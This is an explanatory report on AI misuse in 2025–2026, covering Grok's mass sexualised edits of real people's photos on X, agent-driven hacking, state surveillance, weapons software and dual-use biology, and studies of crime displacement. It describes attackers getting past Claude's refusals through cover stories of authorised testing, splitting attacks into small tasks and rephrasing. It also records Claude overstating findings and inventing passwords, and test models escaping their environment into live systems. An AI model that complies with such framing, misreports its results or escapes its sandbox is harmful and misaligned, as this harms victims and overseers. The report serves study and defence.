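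Children are also reporting more fakes. Under-18s in Britain can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In 2025, they made 397 reports that included imagery they believed was fake, and in the first six months of 2026 they made 420, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The service only added the option to say an image is fake in 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children noticing it.

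### Grok on X

To make and spread a sexual fake, a person used to have to find a tool, get a photograph of the target, make the image in private and then post it somewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok combined all four steps. xAI, which makes Grok, also owns X, where Grok has an account that answers users who mention it. From 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X offered a feature for altering real photographs. A user could now reply to a woman's post with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where her followers could see it.

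On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Many users asked it to remove clothing from pictures of women and children. Their targets included influencers, actresses and apparently ordinary users.

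Some users evidently had motives other than sexual gratification. Indicator reported that Grok added a bikini to a picture of the corpse of Renée Good, whom a US immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to put a Holocaust survivor in a swastika bikini. Such pictures seem meant to insult the target or amuse an audience, which a private undressing app does not provide.

### How many images

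Several groups tried to count the images during the wave or soon after. For The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of Grok's pictures, one to find women and the other to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 pictures and scaled up the result. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined another 20,000. Indicator also cites the detection company Copyleaks, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

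| Counted by | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About 1 a minute |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of images, about 3 million |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images, 1.8 million |
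| Genevieve Oh | One hour on 8 January | Sexualised images | 7,751 |

The CCDH total averages about 190 images a minute, far above the Copyleaks figure. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it watched only part of the stream on the day the surge began. The Times and CCDH figures differ mainly because the Times counted only women.

CCDH's definition was also broad, covering anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the requests or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users may have altered their own pictures, as Musk did. The 3 million is therefore a count of all sexualised pictures. The number made without consent is unknown, though it must have been very large.

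The estimate for children rests on much less data. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, without counting any mistakes in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the range as its minimum and assumes that every sexualised picture meets a legal definition.

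### What xAI and X said

X put the responsibility on users. According to TechSpot, a spokesperson said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and that X removes such content and permanently suspends accounts. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot writes that account's posts, so this is weaker evidence of the company's view than a signed statement would be.

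On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. It declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

Neither company responded when the Times asked for comment on the estimates, so the dispute over numbers is largely between the outside researchers. Musk had already sued CCDH in 2023 over how it gathered data for a study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

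X has also made independent counting difficult. Fontana and colleagues asked it for data on Grok in late 2025, using a right EU law gives researchers, and X refused. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Marsh also says that sexual AI images on X extend well beyond those made with Grok.

### How regulators responded

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by late January, according to Conger and colleagues, and TechSpot also lists France, Australia and Brazil. Ofcom, the British media regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The British government said it had brought forward a ban on creating non-consensual intimate images with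 AI.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The act suits this case better than laws used to prosecute the people who typed the requests, because it lets the Commission examine why X released the feature without working safeguards.

These inquiries have moved far more slowly than the images spread. Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October 2026, nine months after opening it. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In December, as an EU ban on undressing tools took effect, Vergnolle treated the Grok case as a test of whether Europe can enforce the rules it already had.

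### The 51,477 conversations

The most careful count, published by Fontana and colleagues in November 2026, covers the period after X's restrictions. At random times each day between 19 February and 27 March 2026, the researchers used ten accounts created for the purpose to visit the page listing Grok's replies and save the most recent conversations. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules, and say they did it only because X had refused them data. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the roughly 2 million conversations they collected.

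Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that can read both text and pictures, then checked each conversation for cases in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. Pictures were available for 50,041 conversations, and the model flagged 2,643 of them. One researcher reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The share falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

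In a comparison with three human reviewers on 200 conversations, the model rarely missed a case but often raised a false alarm, which is why the two-stage design works. The final figure still depends on one person's judgement of what counts as intimate, because the study used a single reviewer to spare others from seeing the material.

Missing images could affect the share more. Another 1,436 conversations had images that had disappeared by the time of the analysis, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Abusive images seem more likely than others to disappear, but even if all the missing ones had been abusive, the share would have been under 6%.

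This 3% and CCDH's 65% don't show that abuse fell by a factor of 20, because CCDH counted every picture of someone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required a request to sexualise a real person. Abuse probably did fall, since Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis after mid-January, but the study has no data from before the restrictions to measure by how much.

The problem persisted throughout the five weeks covered. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, but it passed 4% on several days and peaked at slightly over 6%.

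The requests came from 839 users, about 4% of those who asked Grok for an image. Most appear only once in the data. The 170 who appear more than once account for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active account for 20%, or about 34 cases each. The real concentration may be higher, because the study sampled only some of Grok's conversations and may have missed other requests from users who appear once. Suspending a few hundred accounts would therefore have removed much of the abuse, at least until their owners opened new ones.

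About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, whereas in 2019 Ajder and colleagues found only women in deepfake pornography. Private individuals made up 23%, but this share is unreliable because the model classified people's public roles correctly only about half the time. Elon Musk was among the people targeted most often.

Three-quarters of the cases combined two or more kinds of alteration, many of which would look harmless on their own, such as a change of clothes or pose. A filter that searches for explicit words will miss such requests. A filter would have to examine the original photograph, the request and the result together to recognise the abuse.

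### Why it happened on X

The Grok episode happened because X already had the photographs, the users and the audience, not because the technology had improved. Undressing apps existed before, but their users had to find them, often pay for them, and show the results elsewhere. At its peak in 2023, the deepfake forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual videos, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok posted roughly 40 times as many sexualised images in nine days, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a picture.

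Public posting also changed the reward for making these images. Someone who made a picture on Grok could get likes and replies immediately, and knew the target might see it. People could act on a passing impulse, without planning or thinking of themselves as makers of pornography. This explanation fits the many people who appear only once in the data.

The platform benefited as well. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Two days later X limited the feature to subscribers, which made abuse more expensive and easier to trace, because payment details can identify people. It also meant that users had to pay X for the feature. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit that criticised the change for making money from the feature without removing the risk.

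The episode complicates Kamachee and colleagues' argument that open weights are a main cause of abuse involving video models, because Grok is a closed model. They now acknowledge in their paper that closed models can also be severely misused when safeguards are weak. But unlike the maker of an open-weight model, xAI could still intervene, and image creation dropped sharply once it restricted the feature.

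In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode for making explicit content. Before the year's end RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, had warned that the video version would lead to sexual abuse, and the news site 404 Media had reported that Grok would publicly generate undressed images of women on X.

Counting explicit content, however, would have made Wan look like a greater concern than Grok. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues measured discussion of Grok's video tool on the same Reddit forums as the open-weight models. Grok's tool accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussion, but its share of ordinary discussion was almost twice as large. The forums showed what enthusiasts preferred, but most of the people who used Grok to undress strangers a few weeks later were probably not enthusiasts and would never have visited those forums.

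## 2025–2026: agents in hacking, surveillance and biological research

Unlike the Grok episode, the change in hacking over the same period came from what the models could newly do.

Google can see misuse of its Gemini models and investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant. It found that up to January 2025, attackers were using Gemini mostly to work faster. They might ask for a translation or help with a faulty script, but they still had to do the breaking in themselves.

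Programmers now hand long jobs to agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run a command on the user's computer, read the result and decide what to try next. Breaking into a network involves much of the same work, because the intruder has to read unfamiliar code, try something and find out why it failed.

### Two cases from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then searched for ways in, collected passwords and helped decide what to take.

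The criminal threatened to publish the data, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock the victim's computers. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and drafted notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 within two or three days. Anthropic reported the demands but not whether anyone paid.

A person directed that operation throughout, but people did much less in the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published three months later. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, attacking about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. The group had built software that split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code at once.

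People chose the targets, decided what to steal and stepped in at a few other points, such as approving the move from scouting to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and working out how to use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings. Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, so the figure measures the amount of activity, not the importance of each decision.

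Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences, and each small job looked legitimate by itself. Real security testers make the same requests with their clients' permission, so a developer that refused all such requests would also hinder people who find weaknesses before criminals do.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. A less experienced group would presumably find that checking harder.

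### The same approach in other hands

Most of the espionage group's tools were free and openly available, and the group mainly contributed the software that coordinated them. Anthropic predicted that others would copy the approach. Its September 2026 threat report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several who did. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they are not typical.

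The table shows how people and agents divided the work in five of the hacking cases.

| Who | Targets | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group resembling the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Sent phishing emails, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malicious software that security products had detected | Chose each target and refined the instructions |
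| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched for unknown flaws in security products, collected public intelligence | Built the system and used its findings |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang | Software companies and their customers | Nearly all of a theft of login tokens from over 40 companies in 34 hours | Set general goals and made the threats |
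| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Tested for weaknesses and exploited them | Set the scope for each target |
| French-speaking activist | 42 political, media and related organisations | Scouted targets and checked findings | Picked the political targets |

The activist, working alone, broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations. For a month the activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, so the keys' owners were billed for the computing and appeared to be behind the activity. The activist also combined the stolen data with older leaks to build an anonymous website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

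The espionage group was at work in September 2025, and by spring 2026 the activist was using agents in a similar way. The extortionist was already using an agent on live networks in August 2025, so the approach did not simply pass from states to individuals. In the meantime, software for coordinating agents spread. Free frameworks now provide much of what the Chinese group had to build for itself, and several of the operations in Anthropic's report used them. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) offers advice on defending against intruders who use such frameworks.

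According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money. A person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation does not necessarily mean more damage. The attacks also relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Agents made the labour cheaper, as chatbots did for fraud. An intruder may now find it worthwhile to have an agent spend an hour on a small company that did not justify a week of skilled work.

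The criminals also found several ways to earn money from one victim. A ShinyHunters affiliate who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from them for reporting security flaws.

### Google's reports

Google described a similar change but dated it later. In November 2025 it reported the first malicious programs that queried a language model while running, and judged that the practice was still at an early stage. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report from Google's threat intelligence group, still described the last quarter of 2025 as a period of productivity gains. By May 2026, Google was describing a move to "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

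That month, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also disclosed the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to develop an attack on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the attack widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have prevented that.

The September edition of Google's report described a theft that took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a criminal who had broken into one organisation's cloud account gave a coding chatbot a simple prompt and some prepared instructions. Agents then ran the campaign, fixed problems as they arose and collected thousands of login details belonging to others. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said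 "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", which is a working assumption for defenders rather than a count.

In November, Google reported what it called the first fully automated cyberattack. The hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the system wrote and launched its own attacks, but on flaws that already had patches. The victims were therefore organisations that had not installed the patches.

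Otto adds that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. That matters much more to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for months than to a criminal who wants to grab data and leave. If Otto is right, full automation should spread among criminals before intelligence agencies. However, Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both kinds of group are adopting systems of several cooperating agents.

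Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition. Anthropic had already used the word "first" for the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people approved the main steps. In September 2026 it described a criminal whose agents broke into live websites unsupervised. Google also had a product to sell, and on the day it published the findings it promoted a defence service that uses Gemini in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

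Still, Google's evidence is partly independent of Anthropic's. CyberInsider reports that the September findings draw on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins as well as activity Google detected on its own services. Investigators who start from the victim can find attacks that used any company's model.

### The 832 banned accounts

Case reports show what the most striking attackers did, but not whether the typical attacker is changing. The best evidence on that is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers picked accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample was not random.

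MITRE ATT&CK is a standard catalogue of what attackers do, with hundreds of techniques sorted under 14 broad tactics. Matching the activity on each account to this catalogue produced 13,873 observations, and the median account had used Claude for 16 techniques.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. With a sum, an account can score well above zero even when one part is zero. For example, someone who has built working malicious software but has no known victim might be rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying those ratings would give 0, while averaging them would give 0.6.

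The researchers chose addition to keep such cases visible. The score therefore ranks how concerning a use of AI is. It does not predict whether an attack would succeed, and an account can score high without having harmed anyone.

In the first six months, about 33% of the accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56% did.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 69% of them develop tools, nearly always malicious software, and 65% disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a network. Those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the best marker of high risk among the techniques.

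Between the first and second halves of the year, users moved slightly towards work inside networks. Searches for user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers conclude that attackers are moving towards the riskiest activities without becoming more skilled.

These changes look too small to explain a rise of 23 percentage points by themselves. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and say that the most common techniques changed little over the year. Some of the rise may come from the cut-off, because if many accounts had scored just below medium, a modest increase in their scores would have moved them above it. Claude also improved during the year, so it probably contributed more to each operation, which would be a real increase in risk.

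Better detection may also explain some of the rise, as the researchers acknowledge. Investigators who can see more of an operation will find more in it to worry about. The researchers needed a detailed record of each account they chose, which may strengthen this effect. They also report growth in the number of attackers using AI, but a selected set of banned accounts cannot show that. The data show how these accounts were divided between low and higher risk.

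### Whether AI replaces skill or labour

Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. In September, Anthropic went further and said that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop repeated much the same claim in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

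Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, came to a different view by studying logs from attackers' computers, where coding agents record the user's requests. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, sorts the activity into writing malware, expanding criminal operations, and looking for flaws in other people's software. Novices produced working malware but could do little to improve it, while experienced users got the same models to build sophisticated tools.

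Unlike a developer's threat report, the logs cover several companies' products and record what attackers asked for even when no developer noticed. But they come only from people careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them.

The two findings partly measure different things, since Anthropic scored how concerning each use was and Talos judged how good the results were. Anthropic's cases also fit the Talos view fairly well. One of the two Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was being considered for a hacking job at another, and the Russian group had its own toolkit. These people knew what to ask for, and AI let them produce as much as a larger team.

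The strongest evidence that AI can replace skill comes from a different case in Anthropic's August 2025 report. North Korean operatives earned money for their government by holding remote programming jobs at technology companies, although they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. However, routine programming is easier than breaking into a defended network, and employers give new staff access to their systems.

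Talos also found that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers told the model that they had permission, and it complied. When a model refused one attacker's request, the attacker switched to a version without restrictions. In another case, a model objected to work on a tool for overwhelming websites with traffic, but the tool already existed.

### Surveillance

Governments often have more data than their staff can read. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found state agencies, their contractors and commercial spyware companies using Claude to process more of it.

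A single office of a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Another user, apparently a contractor for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants who could report on Uyghur fighters in Syria. This person knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

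In Mali, one consultant used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can compile a file on any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement for compiling these files. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform runs on local computers with its own AI models, so the ban did not affect it.

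Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but was not changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Here again, AI helps by saving labour. That can still change who is watched, because an agency with more capacity can monitor people who used to be too unimportant to watch. A Chinese police academy student, for example, had Claude write guidance on the "control" of ten private citizens.

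Claude had refused an earlier request from that operation but complied after the user rephrased it. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiles but helped with many of their requests for software. A program that collects and sorts social media posts looks much the same whether it is for police or marketers.

### Software for weapons

Anthropic also reported for the first time on people using Claude for conventional weapons. It described three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

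A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers while working on guided rockets and long-range missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. In Russia, a small team of freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. A researcher in China built a program for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user in China had Claude draft a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes.

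The weapons developers already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude shortened their work by writing software and documents for them. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group fielded a working weapon, though it could see only part of the programme. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group had also built simulation software that runs without Claude, which it can keep using after a ban.

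The other two cases involved no weapons design. In one, a user in China collected public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers. In the other, a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find foreign suppliers and write them emails that hid who would use the goods. Requests for price quotes or lists of suppliers looked ordinary, but the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls.

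### Biology and the problem of intent

In biology, even a complete record may not show what someone intends. Anthropic described five cases and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. The people involved were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Subject of the research | What the user wanted from Claude | What help the user got |
|---|---|---|
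| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application | Safeguards blocked the application, but Claude later edited research write-ups |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Mostly clerical help from Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A grant application | Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
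| Venoms, with painkillers as a stated aim | A catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Safeguards mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins, for a national research programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Safeguards mostly did not intervene |

Anthropic judged that the model gave limited help in the bird flu case, much less than a stronger model would have. It believes the five cases show that scientists linked to certain states make some effort to use American models for research that could serve harmful ends, but it does not consider them evidence of an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity from institutions linked to such states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

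Biology is a difficult case because so much of it is dual-use. A scientist who learns which genes help a virus evade the immune system could use that knowledge to weaken the virus for a vaccine or to preserve its ability to cause disease. Anthropic's safeguards let through the grant application on viruses related to smallpox because it was about weakening one of them.

Asking the scientists would not settle the matter either, since most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, believed their work was basic or defensive. Anyone who openly tells a chatbot they plan to make a weapon is probably not very sophisticated. Klein told The New York Times that the company does not see people behaving like comic-book villains, and called the cases "an incredibly nuanced situation".

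Investigators therefore look at the circumstances. In the chikungunya case the work was to take place at a military research institute, and in the toxin case the user told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Other users hid their location or identity, but scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services have to hide to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional restrictions, not for the research. Whether those two cases count as misuse depends on whether the research may cause harm, which people outside the programmes cannot easily establish.

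Better detection solves only part of this problem. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask a model about viruses has a harmful plan, and that a system classifies 99% of people correctly. Among 10,000 users, it would flag the one dangerous person and about 100 innocent ones. About 99% of the people flagged would be innocent, so acting on the flags would mostly obstruct legitimate research.

Anthropic designed its biology safeguards for a narrower purpose, to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It concluded from the venom and toxin cases that no filter can prevent the harm from this research while allowing its benefits. It now argues that developers should offer the most powerful biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

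### Models below the frontier

Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The stronger Fable and Mythos models appear only once, in a rival developer's attempt to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Stronger safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, and the public cannot use Mythos. Anthropic may also have missed some cases.

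The finding that Claude gave limited help applies only to particular models. Anthropic was confident that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

In an incident disclosed in July 2026, OpenAI models whose safeguards had been deliberately relaxed for an authorised test escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. This was an early indication of what stronger models might do in hacking, but nobody had intended it, so it was not misuse. Biasini argues that the capability now exists and that attackers will sooner or later use it maliciously. Four months after the disclosure, Google reported a fully automated attack by criminals, although that attack used flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

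## What people do when a tool or site is closed to them

People who meet a refusal or a ban sometimes carry on another way. One attacker studied by Cisco Talos switched to an unrestricted version of a model after it refused a request, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT declined to plan it. Such cases can make safeguards look less effective than they are, because investigators rarely hear about people who give up after a refusal. Criminologists have faced the same problem in studying locks, street lights and police patrols, and have found that offenders move on less often than most people expect.

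### Why offenders move, and why many do not

Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, describes five forms of displacement, in which offenders respond to a crackdown by changing the place, time, target, method or offence. Someone who loses access to an undressing site might use another site, wait and open a new account, pick a different victim, run an open-weight model at home, or harass the same person with threats instead. If a newcomer takes over from an offender who has stopped, Guerette calls it replacement rather than displacement.

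The usual explanation is that offenders weigh the reward against the effort and the risk, often hastily and with poor information. Blocking one route makes offending harder or riskier, and people move only if their next-best option still seems worthwhile. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. After police and street closures disrupted a London prostitution market, many of the women left the trade, which they had entered because it was an easy way to earn money.

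A rival view, that some people have a fixed drive to offend and so crime blocked in one place must move to another, may be roughly true of a few people. The Center expects career criminals, addicts and people who offend for money to look harder for a substitute than opportunists do. Offenders also prefer places and methods they already know, so when they move, they tend not to go far.

Prevention can also reduce crime beyond its target, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Burglars who hear about new patrols may not know where the patrols stop, so they may also avoid the surrounding streets.

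### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) provide the most cited count of how often crime moves when it is blocked, in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding without trying to change the offender. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of change, such as crime moving to another place or time, giving about 570 checks. Displacement, where crime shifts elsewhere or takes another form, appeared in 26% of the checks. Diffusion, where crime also falls beyond what the measure targeted, appeared in 27%.

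| What offenders might change | Checks | Displacement found | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The totals are nearly equal only because of the first row. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. The figures for place are probably the least relevant to people who misuse AI, because distance discourages movement between places, while they can change tools or targets without leaving home.

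These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the evaluations had weak designs. The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to estimate that, and in those the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction in crime.

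Later reviews broadly agree. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) covered measures in larger areas and found no significant overall evidence of displacement or diffusion. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers research up to March 2021, reports some displacement in 38 of 69 studies (55%) and some diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). These percentages are higher partly because the review counts whole studies, and a study that checks for five kinds of displacement has five chances to find one.

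All of these reviews mostly cover physical places and crimes that police record. The Center warns that evaluators may miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment cards are a closer parallel to AI, because the block was technical and criminals could respond from anywhere. Thieves could copy a card's magnetic stripe with a cheap reader. Between 2004 and 2006, Britain moved to cards with a chip that is much harder to copy, and customers typed a PIN instead of signing. The chip did not protect remote purchases, which are those made online, by phone or by post.

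*Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) found that losses from counterfeit British cards fell by over 63% from 2004 to 2010, while the share of card fraud from remote purchases grew from 30% to 62%. The table combines its figures with those in *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK* (Pinsent Masons) and *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). The first two figures for remote fraud are estimates based on the percentages in the 2012 paper.

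| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2010 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £130 million | £48 million | £24 million |
| Lost or stolen cards | £114 million | £44 million | £93 million |
| Remote purchases | about £151 million | about £226 million | £409 million |
| All card fraud | £504 million | £365 million | £566 million |

Criminals seemed to move online, as the payments industry said at the time, but online shopping was growing just as fast. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reported that remote fraud was 29% higher in the first half of 2005 than a year earlier. According to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, online shopping rose from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008, an average of about 30% a year. Remote fraud rose by 243% over those seven years and online shopping by 524%, so fraud fell relative to online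 spending. The comparison is loose, since remote fraud includes phone and postal orders and the shopping figure does not.

The growth of online shopping could therefore explain the whole British rise. Displacement may still have contributed, since without it better checks might have cut remote fraud much further. The French evidence for displacement is stronger. King found that losses at French shops fell by over 35% between 2004 and 2009, while remote fraud grew faster than remote spending.

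The clearest displacement was to other countries. British cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals copied the stripes and used the counterfeit cards where shops did not yet read chips. Counterfeit losses reached £169.8 million in 2008, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*. They had been £130 million before the change, so the policy would have looked like a failure that year. The losses then fell as other countries adopted chips.

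The United States began its switch in 2015, and the evidence there is mixed. King found that fraud on remote payments across all card types rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100 between 2015 and 2016, while the in-person rate fell. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, looked only at debit cards and found no such surge. On the largest networks, the remote rate rose by 2.6 cents in the two years before the switch and by less than 2 cents in the two years after. Hayashi suggests that remote payments were already better protected than they had been in Europe, and that criminals had less reason to move because they could still use the magnetic stripe in shops. This fits the idea that people move when the old route becomes worse than the next one.

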